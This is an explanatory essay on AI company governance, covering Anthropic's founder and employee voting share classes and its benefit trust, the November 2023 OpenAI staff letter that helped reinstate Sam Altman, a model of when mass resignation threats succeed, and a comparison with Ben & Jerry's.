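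Founders also hold shares with extra votes at the listed owners of other frontier AI labs. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control just over half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, while staff receive Class C stock, which carries none. Meta's staff receive shares with one vote each, but Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes through ten-vote shares. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, Elon Musk also has shares with extra votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, up from about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Alphabet and Meta have no special voting class for employees, which makes Anthropic's Class E unusual.

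### The rules before the listing

Anthropic's founders did not always have this majority. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported on a plan to give the company's leaders extra votes for the first time. Anthropic then asked its shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Employees who already owned voting shares could presumably vote on it.

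Until then, as loops describes, common shareholders elected two directors, holders of voting preferred stock elected one and the trust elected four. Investors in private companies usually hold preferred stock, while founders and employees hold common. The common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. The founders together held about 1.7 billion shares, far more than the roughly 250 million owned by staff.

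Staff could in theory have changed that balance by exercising their options. Exercising all 1.8 billion would have brought their holding to about 2.05 billion common shares, or 55 percent of the combined total. But many of the options had not vested, exercising them all would have cost more than $5 billion, and a private voting agreement may have limited how common shareholders could vote. Even so, the staff's potential share of the vote for those two seats was much larger than their share of the general vote today. When the company listed, the Class F share gave the founders a majority that staff cannot overcome by exercising options.

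### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described the trust as an independent body, but the original design let shareholders change it without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agreed. The required majority rose as the trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticised the secrecy of these rules and argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders opposed.

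An earlier version of Anthropic's charter offered two ways to reach such a majority. The first required separate approval from several groups, including holders of 75 percent of the voting preferred stock outside the earliest series. The second required 85 percent of all general votes, not counting the trust's shares, so any group with more than 15 percent of those votes could block it.

The 85 percent threshold probably did not let shareholders abolish the trust without its consent. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* read the earlier charter as preserving the trust's special stock until the trust agreed to convert it, though it called that reading "crazy" and probably a misunderstanding. In October 2026, loops found the same requirement in the charter then in force, which required both the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. On that reading, the shareholder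 vote was an extra condition for changes the trustees had already accepted. Any power to remove the trust without its consent had to come from the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

Anthropic published the trust and founder agreements with its October filing. Two days later, after a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz wrote that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust.

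The ordinary votes of founders and staff are not enough to make that true under anything like the old 85 percent rule. The founders' special share gives them 50.1 percent. To reach 85 percent, they would need another 34.9 points, or about 70 percent of all Class A votes. The founders' own shares carry about 14 percent of Class A votes and the shares staff already own carry another 2 percent, which brings founders and staff to 58 percent of the general vote. Even if staff turned every option and award into shares, the two groups would have about 66 percent and would still need the support of many outside investors.

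Mowshowitz's claim therefore makes sense only if employees have a separate vote, and Class E stock is the obvious candidate. It carries no right to the company's money and elects no directors, so its purpose must be to let holders approve or block particular decisions. Reuters also reported that Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the trust's special stock goes away, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If that happened, the company's public benefit rules would still bind the directors.

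Mowshowitz is therefore probably right that founders and employees can act together against the trust. "Overrule" can be misleading, though, because the trust does not run the company and makes few decisions they could reverse. The important power is changing or ending the trust's right to choose four directors. If that requires approval from both the founders and Class E, the employees can veto any attempt by the founders to take control of the whole board.

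This would also greatly change who can limit the trust. Critics of the earlier rules worried that profit-seeking investors, perhaps including Amazon and Google, might gather enough votes to remove it. Under the arrangement Mowshowitz describes, removing it would no longer require outside investors' votes, and its survival could depend on people who work for the founders.

### Who the Class E voters are

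On the cover of its filing, Anthropic limits Class E to "certain limited matters", which Popular AI calls "specified protections". How well Class E represents the staff on these matters depends partly on how Anthropic distributes the shares. Because the class carries no economic rights, the company could give every employee one share or tie the number to their other holdings.

Whether staff votes were counted per person or by equity would make a large difference. On Hill's estimates, the roughly 2,500 employees with less than $10 million each had at most $25 billion between them. This group would have 47 percent of the votes if each person had one vote. If votes followed equity, it would have at most about 11 percent, while the 598 richest employees would have at least 26 percent.

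One vote per person would give more power to recent hires, who have less money at stake but may depend more on their salaries. Votes weighted by equity would favour early employees. Many of them can afford to resign, but they have more to lose if the share price falls.

Class E could also separate an employee's vote from their financial interest. Employees who sell Class A shares lose the votes that come with them. Class E is a different share, so an employee who sold all their Class A stock could still vote on the trust's future, unless the charter ties Class E to Class A. That employee would have less to gain from protecting the share price.

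Rijo reports that Anthropic employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor. This suggests that someone who leaves for a university, a charity or retirement may keep the vote, since Anthropic would hardly need a special rule for competitors if every departing employee lost the stock. Former employees would be especially independent voters, because Anthropic could no longer dismiss or promote them. The competitor rule is reasonable because a rival's staff should not help decide who controls Anthropic, but it also takes the vote away from a researcher who resigns over safety and continues the same work at another lab.

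### A check on the founders, or votes they can count on

One argument for Class E as a check is that employees see safety tests, internal disagreements and training problems that outside investors may never hear about. They can judge whether the founders want to weaken the trust because it has performed badly or because it constrains them. The co-founders cannot vote in the class. A formal vote also lets employees refuse a proposal without resigning, which OpenAI's staff could not do in 2023.

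The opposing argument is that the founders run the company that hires, pays and promotes these voters. Anthropic can also change the electorate by hiring. If it doubled its staff and gave each person one vote, current employees' share of the Class E votes would fall from all to half. Companies can often see how registered shareholders voted unless they have promised a confidential ballot, so an employee might hesitate to oppose a proposal that the chief executive supports. Most employees also own shares or options, so if the trust's directors delayed a profitable model, founders and staff would both lose money.

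Class E's effect on the trust depends on the rule it replaces. If the founders could otherwise remove the trust on their own, an employee vote may protect the trust and can't weaken it, even if staff always side with the founders. If removal would otherwise require the trust's consent or outside investors' support, an employee vote makes removal easier when staff side with the founders. The earlier rules were closer to the second case, so the employee vote probably leaves the trust less secure unless staff are willing to oppose the founders.

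A confidential ballot, votes for former employees and a high required majority would all make Class E a stronger check, but it would only check the founders if staff disagreed with them. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff backed the chief executive against the board in a fight over who controlled the company.

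## The November 2023 letter at OpenAI

Altman was out of his job at OpenAI from Friday 17 November 2023 until late on Tuesday 21 November, San Francisco time. Before he returned, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit. Employees had no vote in the dispute, but they could leave. Many of them were also about to sell shares to an outside investor at three times the price of seven months earlier.

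Much of the detail comes from *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he co-founded, and its leaders of betraying the company's charitable purpose. Several people at the centre of the events gave sworn testimony before or during the trial in spring 2026. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), the jury sided with OpenAI after the company's lawyers argued that Musk had sued too late. The jurors did not have to decide whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

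### The dismissal and the weekend

OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that after he discussed Altman's conduct with the three outside directors, they asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In video testimony reported by Fortune (2026), Toner also described a pattern rather than a single cause, including Altman's resistance to board oversight. Field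 (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that on 16 November the four directors other than Altman and Brockman signed the dismissal and named Murati interim chief executive.

The board announced its decision around midday on Friday. It said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors but gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as chairman. He resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor.

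Fortune (2025) reported that Altman first thought of starting another AI company with Brockman. Airbnb head Brian Chesky and investor Ron Conway helped talk him out of it. Altman instead gathered advisers at his San Francisco house and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", a phrase from a New Yorker investigation that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16* (2026).

By Saturday OpenAI's investors were pressing for Altman's return. The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and take him back, but had let a deadline pass without doing so. The board also discussed a merger with Anthropic, but the talks ended without a deal. Sutskever testified that Anthropic initially expressed "excitement" about the idea. Drew, a reporter at The Information, wrote that the merger could have put Dario Amodei in charge of both companies.

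OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that the answer at the time was "definitely" no.

Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate. D'Angelo tried to persuade the other directors to compromise on the board's membership, but Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told him the compromise would not work. Field describes 78 text messages between Altman and Murati that began that evening. When Altman asked how the talks were going, Murati answered "directionally very bad" and said the directors wanted a new chief executive that night. They chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming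 site Twitch.

Within hours, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft "together with colleagues" (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and relied on its models. The announcement came before the American stock market opened on Monday, and it gave OpenAI's staff a place to work if they left.

### What the letter demanded

The letter became public on Monday 20 November. Its signers attacked the board's conduct but did not argue for Altman's merits. They called the board incapable of overseeing OpenAI and complained that the directors had never backed up their allegations, had replaced Murati after two days, and had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

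Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced the threat and the demands. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs for all OpenAI employees. They then wrote, more firmly, that they would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, after appointing two new lead independent directors and reinstating Altman and Brockman. As examples of suitable directors, they named Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year.

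Employees who signed the letter did not resign by doing so, and nothing bound them to resign later. They did not ask for a staff seat on the board or a vote for holders of profit participation units (PPUs). They demanded the reinstatement of two executives and the removal of the people who supervised those executives.

### Who wrote it and how it spread

Business Insider reported in December 2023 that the letter's drafters were a group of long-serving employees who had the most influence in the company and the most money at stake. This is compatible with Murati's deposition testimony that staff, not Microsoft, organised the letter, as summarised in Particle's *OpenAI Trial*.

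On the day of the letter, Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that "I understand one of the VC firms helped draft" the petition. Shontell was Fortune's editor-in-chief and probably had a source, but the article named neither the source nor the firm. No second source has publicly confirmed the report.

It is plausible but unproven that venture firms helped employees organise the letter. Murati's testimony does not rule it out, because she was answering a question about Microsoft, and employees can organise a petition with an investor's help. The venture firms had a strong motive, and Taylor, whom the letter named, was reportedly on a list of possible directors that investors had drawn up that weekend. That overlap is weak evidence, because OpenAI's executives were in the same negotiations and could have picked up his name there.

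The evidence of management's involvement is much better. Murati was the letter's first signatory and called it "our petition" in a text to Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. When Altman messaged Murati to ask whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, she replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Altman therefore knew about a staff letter before the board received it. He may have been asking about an earlier draft, since the published version mentions Murati's replacement and the new Microsoft team, so someone must have finished it late on Sunday or afterwards. The messages Field quotes don't show that Altman wrote any of the letter.

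The letter built on a weekend campaign on X, where hundreds of employees had posted hearts to support Altman and many had posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people". The letter circulated inside the company overnight, and the journalist Kara Swisher then published it on X. Techweez (2023) reported that 505 of 770 employees, or about two thirds, had signed by then.

The number of signatories rose through the day. The Decoder (2023) cites posts by two employees, Lilian Weng, who put the total at about 650, and Will Depue, who later put it at 730. In between, CNBC reported 667, according to AllSides' *Hundreds of OpenAI employees threaten to follow Altman to Microsoft* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), citing people with direct knowledge, reported that 747 people had signed by the end of Monday. That was 97 percent of the staff, all but 23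 people. Field gives a final figure of more than 750.

Sutskever was among the early signers of the letter demanding Altman's return, four days after he had signed the document dismissing him. "Ilya signed our petition," Murati told Scott early on Monday, adding that the board seemed close to resigning. Sutskever also wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

### The settlement

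The board had four members after Altman and Brockman were removed, so when Sutskever switched to Altman's side, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley could still outvote Sutskever. Shontell identified D'Angelo as the director most likely to switch next. His switch would have split the board two against two.

The three held out through Monday and most of Tuesday. Shear said that he would investigate how the board had handled the dismissal, according to PYMNTS, but the signatures kept coming. Late on Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. The signers got most of what they had demanded:

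| Demand in the letter | Result |
|---|---|
| All current directors resign | Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left, but D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor became chairman and the economist Lawrence Summers joined, but Hurd did not |
| Reinstate Altman | He returned as chief executive, without a board seat at first |
| Reinstate Brockman | He returned as president, without a board seat |

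Altman also accepted an investigation into his conduct, a concession the letter had not mentioned. The departing directors had insisted on it, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the New Yorker's reporting. The same summary notes that Taylor and Summers joined the board after close conversations with Altman, so Altman had a say in who would oversee the investigation.

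The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had concluded Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal". He rejoined the board, and three new outside directors joined at the same time. OpenAI did not publish a written report, and many current and former employees told the New Yorker that this shocked them. The people who signed the letter, who had complained that the board gave no evidence for dismissing Altman, received very little explanation of why he was cleared.

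In a statement on 30 November 2023, Taylor (2023) said he intended to step away as chairman once the transitional work was done. He was still chairman when he testified in May 2026, and he praised Altman as "forthright" with the board.

### The share sale

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's staff were partway through a tender offer. A group led by Thrive Capital, a New York investment firm, had offered to buy their PPUs at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Holders had until the beginning of December to accept, and Thrive had not yet sent any money.

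The sale was far larger than the one before it. That April, investors including Thrive had bought about $300 million of shares at a valuation of $29 billion, according to Fortune (2023). The Information reported that the new buyers planned to spend up to $1 billion, and possibly more. Ashton Kutcher's firm, Sound Ventures, had committed about $100 million of that before the dismissal. Split equally among current employees, $1 billion would have come to about $1.3 million each. But the buyers could also purchase from other holders, and long-serving staff had much more to sell than recent hires.

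The higher price also raised the value of the equity that staff were not selling. Best of AI, summarising Business Insider's article, put a typical equity package at $2 million over four years, on top of a base salary starting at about $300,000. A package worth $2 million at April's valuation would have been worth nearly $6 million at the new one, if the units' value rose in proportion to the company's.

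Shontell wrote on Monday that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. The New Yorker's later account supports this. According to the summary of its investigation, Thrive put its investment on hold and signalled that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. If that is right, staff who heard about it before they signed would have known that one of the company's investors had tied their payout to the outcome of the dispute, but it is not clear how many did.

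The sale resumed almost at once, and nobody who signed the letter lost the chance to sell because of the five days. The Information reported that the sale was going ahead again after Altman's return and would probably close in December. OpenAI kept the $86 billion valuation and gave staff an extra month to decide, until 5 January 2024, according to HRKatha's *No change in OpenAI’s tender offer plan for employees* (2023).

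### Why staff signed

Nobody has published a survey of the signers. The evidence about their motives comes from a few senior witnesses, public posts, and unnamed employees who spoke to Business Insider. Several other outlets summarised the Business Insider article, so their versions are not separate confirmation.

DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), citing Business Insider, quotes an employee who conceded that Altman was "not the best CEO" but said that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake. A financial motive also fits the timing of the sale, the report that the drafters were long-serving staff with large holdings, and employees' lack of interest in the jobs Microsoft had promised. Employees saw Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic, and a former employee called the threat to go there "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Microsoft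 had verbally agreed to match their pay, but some doubted that it would match their equity, so a signer who cared only about money would have wanted the threat to succeed without anyone carrying it out.

The sale alone cannot explain 747 signatures. Recent hires had few vested units to sell in December, although their unvested equity gave them a stake in the company's survival. Brockman and the three researchers who left on Friday had no job offer from Microsoft and risked their place in the sale. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday after the dismissal he was not worried about losing his equity, though his lawyer would not let him say what it was worth. By May 2026 his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. With that much money in the company, he had some reason to play down its importance, but he had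 also risked his stake by voting to dismiss Altman.

Those early resignations are the best evidence of loyalty to Altman. Four senior people gave up their jobs within hours, a sacrifice that posting a heart on X did not require. Dozens more employees reportedly announced that they were leaving when the board appointed Shear. However, the two most prominent signers were poor examples of loyalty. Sutskever had wanted Altman dismissed, and had written the directors a memo saying that Altman lied to his own executives. Murati had supplied much of the material for that memo. In September 2022 she had also written a list of complaints about Altman's management, apparently shared with him, which described "constant panic" and chaos around projects. Some of the less prominent signers may have had similar doubts. A signature showed that a person preferred Altman's return to the alternative that Monday,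 which was Shear and an exodus to Microsoft.

The board's silence made that choice easier. The directors had a memo full of screenshots, but staff saw only a short statement and an assurance that the dismissal was not about "malfeasance". Nadella testified that he never got a clear explanation either. Sutskever later called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced, and criticised the legal advice it had received. Staff also did not know how large a part their own colleagues had played in the decision. Toner testified that Murati's concerns had been a significant factor, but that Murati was "totally uninterested in telling her team" about this. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which side would win, without realising that she could decide the outcome herself.

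Toner had an interest in this account, because it moved some of the blame for the board's failure to Murati. The screenshots and Murati's own messages still make it hard to dismiss. On Sunday night she told Altman that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. She signed the letter anyway, so at least one leading signer had been given an explanation. The demands also went well beyond asking for reasons. Employees who mainly wanted to know what Altman had done could have accepted Shear's investigation and waited for the results. Fewer employees would probably have signed after a fuller public explanation, but it is hard to say how many fewer, since by Monday the sale and the company were already in danger.

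Sutskever's testimony suggests that fear of collapse was a motive for signing. He said at the trial that he had put his life into OpenAI and "didn't want it to be destroyed". The executives had warned the board that the company would collapse, and by Monday that looked realistic. The president and several leading researchers had left, the board had chosen its second replacement chief executive in three days, and investors were discussing whether they might lose their whole stake. An employee who thought badly of Altman could still reasonably have signed to save the company.

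However, the signatures created part of the danger. On Friday OpenAI had lost its chief executive and a few colleagues, which most companies survive. By Monday evening it stood to lose 97 percent of its staff if the directors refused to give in. Each new signature made staying worse for those who had not signed, because they might be left in an empty company with worthless units. Even people who thought the letter was a mistake therefore had a reason to sign.

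Foreign employees had an additional worry. Workers on the common H-1B visa generally have up to 60 days after a job ends to find another employer to sponsor them, change their status or leave the country. The prospect of OpenAI's collapse was frightening for visa holders, and Microsoft's promise of a job mattered more to them than to their American colleagues. Resigning was also riskier for them, because Microsoft would have to file new paperwork. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned to join his company, and extended the offer to staff whose visas might be affected, according to Fortune (2023). The number of OpenAI employees who held such visas is not public, and no signer is on record as citing visa concerns as a reason for signing.

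Pressure from colleagues probably mattered most among the later signers. Business Insider's sources said that many people felt pressured to sign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI safety researcher who did not sign, later described such pressure too, although he agreed that the board should resign and objected only to details of the letter. Toner said in May 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Colleagues and managers could see who had signed, and the company's acting head until the night before was first on the list. By the afternoon, declining to sign was no longer neutral, because it put an employee in a small and shrinking minority.

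The letter already had a clear majority when the count stood at 505, and about 240 more people signed by the end of Monday. Some of them had presumably been asleep, travelling or unsure, so at most about 240 people followed the crowd in those hours. Pressure is a weaker explanation for the first few hundred, who signed overnight before anyone could be sure the letter would succeed.

The motives reinforced one another. A small group of senior staff who were attached to Altman or had a great deal of money at stake started the letter. The board gave everyone else no reason to resist it. Once several hundred people had signed, fear for the company and for their standing with colleagues was enough to persuade most of the rest. On this reading, the pending sale strengthened the letter and sped it up, but staff might well have revolted without it. The sale's clearest effect was to put long-serving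 employees, who might have been willing to challenge Altman, on the same side as the investors who wanted him back.

### The letter, Microsoft and the investors

Investors and executives also pressed the board, and much of the pressure came before the staff letter. Negotiations had begun by Saturday, when they were asking for Altman's return and the directors discussed resigning. No public list of signatures existed yet. The directors then took a harder position and appointed Shear. After the letter appeared, they held out for more than a day against nearly the entire workforce.

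Microsoft's job offer gave the staff's threat to resign much of its force. *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) argues that Nadella forced the board to act by guaranteeing a job to anyone who left. The letter relied on the same guarantee. Without it, staff could have resigned individually and joined different companies, but they could not have threatened to rebuild OpenAI's research team under Altman within weeks.

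The offer may have been especially effective against directors who put the mission ahead of the company. Toner had reportedly said that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its purpose. But if the staff moved to Microsoft together, their research would continue inside a listed company over which the nonprofit had no authority. For a director worried about how Altman would develop powerful AI, that was arguably worse than having him back under a new board. This is an inference from the directors' position, and they have not testified to it. The move would also have been slower than it sounded because, as TechCentral pointed out, staff could not simply replicate their OpenAI work at Microsoft.

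Microsoft needed the staff as well. Its offer would have been worth little if only Altman, Brockman and a few friends had accepted. On Monday morning, Murati urged Nadella to make a public statement of support so that researchers would not go to Google DeepMind or Musk instead. The signatures showed the directors that the researchers were at least willing to say they would move together. The job offer and the letter would each have been much less threatening without the other.

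The venture investors had less direct power. They had no votes, and the suit some of them were considering against the directors would have been difficult. Like OpenAI's employees, they had signed terms that put the company's charter before their own financial interests. One of Fortune's sources said that several firms would help pay for a case, but it was unclear what they would allege. The investors were also in a weaker position than Microsoft, which could hire Altman. If he worked there, they could not invest in a new Altman company. Beltran (2023), in *OpenAI’s investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back*, noted that Microsoft's shares rose nearly 2 percent on Monday to a record close, while the venture firms faced the possible loss of their investment.

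Thrive's control over the tender offer was probably the investors' most useful leverage, because it gave employees a financial reason to press the board. The directors of the charity did not stand to gain from the share sale, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so they could ignore its cancellation. But employees would lose a chance to sell their shares, and the directors could not run OpenAI without its staff. If Thrive did make the purchase conditional on Altman's return, some of the staff pressure on the board came indirectly from investors.

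The terms of the settlement also reflect Microsoft's influence. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, although he described their input as suggestions. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that people familiar with Microsoft's thinking told Bloomberg on Monday that the company wanted the directors to resign and OpenAI's governance to change, and that it might ask for a larger role on the board. By the end of November Microsoft had a non-voting observer's seat. OpenAI's employees, who had supplied the letter's signatures, had no representative on the new board, and they would not have Microsoft and Thrive on their side the next time they disagreed with Altman.

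## When a mass threat to quit can force a board's hand

One employee's threat to resign puts little pressure on a board. If nearly all employees make the same threat, as they did at OpenAI in November 2023, the board may be left without enough staff to run the company. Employees find it hard to coordinate such a threat because each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do.

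### The choice each employee faces

In this hypothetical example with invented figures, a company's board has just dismissed its chief executive. Staying is worth $3 million to each employee over the next few years, in salary and unvested shares, if everyone else stays. That value falls in proportion as colleagues leave, reaching zero if all of them go. Leaving alone is worth $1 million, the pay from an ordinary job elsewhere. Leaving with others is worth more, up to $2 million if everyone goes, because a complete research team can bargain for better terms or raise money for its own company.

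If *p* is the fraction of colleagues an employee expects to leave, staying is worth 3 − 3*p* million dollars and leaving is worth 1 + *p* million. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so the employee does better to leave only if they expect more than half of their colleagues to leave.

| Colleagues leaving | Staying | Leaving, no job offer | Leaving, with an offer to hire everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
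| None | $3.0m | $1.0m | $2.0m |
| 20% | $2.4m | $1.2m | $2.0m |
| 40% | $1.8m | $1.4m | $2.0m |
| 50% | $1.5m | $1.5m | $2.0m |
| 60% | $1.2m | $1.6m | $2.0m |
| All | $0 | $2.0m | $2.0m |

The last column adds a large employer that promises jobs to all staff, on terms that make leaving worth $2 million no matter how many accept. This lowers the tipping point from half the staff to a third, or from 385 people to about 257 in a company of 770. If everyone left, they would each get $2 million even without the offer. The offer works by protecting people who commit early, before they know whether anyone will follow.

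For other figures, the tipping point is (*S* − *L*) / (*D* + *G*), where *S* is the value of staying in an intact company, *L* is the value of leaving alone, *D* is what a stayer loses if everyone else goes, and *G* is what a leaver gains if everyone else comes too. On either side of that point, expectations are self-fulfilling, because each employee does best by doing what they expect everyone else to do. A company can therefore swing between everyone staying and everyone leaving in a few days, even though hardly anyone has changed their opinion of the chief executive.

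The sum excludes vested shares because an employee ordinarily keeps them after quitting. These shares lose value if colleagues leave, whether or not their owner also leaves, so they give every holder a reason to want the dispute settled but no reason to stay or quit.

Signing a letter is also much less risky than leaving. Signers have to leave only if the board refuses, and even then they can back out. The main risk is ending up on the losing side. Suppose that signing a letter that fails costs an employee $200,000 in lost promotions, and that refusing to sign one that succeeds costs the same. Signing is then the safer choice once the letter looks more likely to succeed than fail, which employees can judge hour by hour from a running count of signatures. But because signing commits employees to so little, a board can reasonably doubt how many would really leave.

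Real employees also differ in how many names they need to see before they sign. If ten people out of 100 will sign at once and all the others wait for 15 names, the letter stops at ten. With five more early signers, everyone would have signed. The outcome therefore depends heavily on a few people who are willing to sign early because they have good outside offers or strong feelings, and a failed letter may be poor evidence of what most staff wanted.

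### What makes the threat credible

The conditions follow from the same sum:

- The staff have scarce skills, so the board can't replace them before customers and investors give up on the company.
- Another employer has guaranteed them jobs, which raises the value of leaving early.
- They share a stake that loses value as people leave. This makes staying behind risky.
- They can communicate quickly enough to see how many others have joined before the board can respond.
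- The people they are threatening cannot run the company without them, and care whether it keeps running.

All of these held at OpenAI in 2023, although Toner's reported remark about destroying the company put the last in some doubt. Even recent hires shared the stake. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023 and 770 by late that year, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, so more than half of the people who could sign had been there for less than a year. Few of them can have had much vested equity, but they stood to lose their unvested units if everyone left.

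### Which threats the shares make cheap

If a letter prevents a collapse that would halve the share price, an employee with $10 million of vested shares to sell avoids losing $5 million. If the letter instead makes the company hold back a profitable model and the price drops by 10 percent, the same employee loses $1 million, even though the board gave in and nobody had to resign. Anthropic's staff held about $232 billion in shares and awards when the company listed, so a 10 percent fall would cost them about $23 billion together.

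A purely selfish employee might ignore that cost, because one signature hardly changes the outcome and the share price falls just as far for colleagues who refuse to sign. But the organisers have to persuade other people to sign. If the letter protects the share price, they can tell each colleague that signing will save them money, and investors have a reason to help. If it lowers the price, they have to ask everyone for a sacrifice, and investors will oppose them. A rival might still want researchers who leave over safety, but it has less reason to guarantee jobs to thousands of people who demanded that their employer build or sell less.

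*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites a Harvard Law Review note that describes the same bias. The note calls employees paid in equity "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about a company's social mission.

A counterargument is that some staff put the mission, or their own reputation, above money. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 to found Anthropic, when nobody could know that it would make them richer, and four senior people resigned on the day the board dismissed Altman. Anthropic tries to hire people who put the mission first. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), citing Axios, reports that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous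 forum that they had honestly said they would not be happy. The question probably screens out few determined applicants, because some of them pay more than $4,000 for interview coaching and can guess the preferred answer. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried about keeping employees who are committed to the mission.

Conviction lowers an employee's tipping point. If an employee would pay $1 million to stop working for a company they think reckless, leaving on their own is worth $2 million to them instead of $1 million, and their tipping point falls from a half to a quarter. Such employees can start a letter threatening to quit, but whether it spreads depends on colleagues who don't share their conviction and whose shares give them a reason not to sign. Employees with strong views can still resign one at a time, but a board can usually survive that.

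### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, study boards like the one OpenAI's staff defeated. They use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who answer to no shareholder and can put a company's mission ahead of its investors' money. They know of only three companies that combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors and a mission sharply at odds with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Critics usually complain that guardians will do too little, because they need investors' money and employees' cooperation. Fried and Reiter add the opposite danger, that guardians will harm investors and also defeat their own mission. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk".

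When Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. The board would protect the brand and its social mission, and Unilever would run operations and finance. The two sides settled disputes in private for about two decades. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened and lawsuits followed. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall in Unilever's market value over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion, though a failed bid for another company's consumer health business also hurt the shares. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee a permanent right to sell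 the ice cream in Israel, the opposite of what the directors had wanted.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. They argue that the directors acted at least partly out of concern for safety, but nearly wiped out the investors and left Altman in charge. Researchers whom Fried and Reiter count among the most safety-minded, including Sutskever and Murati, later founded competitors.

The conclusion about Ben & Jerry's is firmer than the one about OpenAI. Altman would also have stayed in charge if OpenAI's board had done nothing, so the claim that firing him damaged the mission depends on the departures, which may have had other causes. Murati's departure is an awkward example because she signed the letter that brought Altman back. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may have had reasons other than safety, and they say only that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe".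 Three companies are a small sample, and Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

The paper says less about how differently the two boards lost. Unilever needed about a year to undo the decision by Ben & Jerry's directors. More than four years passed before the brand's new owner, which Unilever had spun off, forced them out by changing the bylaws, and they are contesting that in court. OpenAI's staff and their allies defeated its board in five days. OpenAI's directors had much more formal power, since they controlled the whole business and Ben & Jerry's directors controlled only part of one. But OpenAI's directors depended on 770 people they could not replace, whereas Unilever could keep making ice cream whatever Ben & Jerry's directors did, and no group of employees could have ended that dispute by leaving.

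Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's current directors will provoke another crisis soon, partly because directors who hold back a project must expect key engineers to take it to another company or start their own. The threat of departures can therefore restrain a board even if no one writes a letter, and it pushes the board towards building the technology. OpenAI's 2025 charter tells its directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money, on matters of safety and security. So on those matters they should give no weight to a complaint about lost share value, but a warning that the same research will continue at a less careful company would still count because it concerns the mission.

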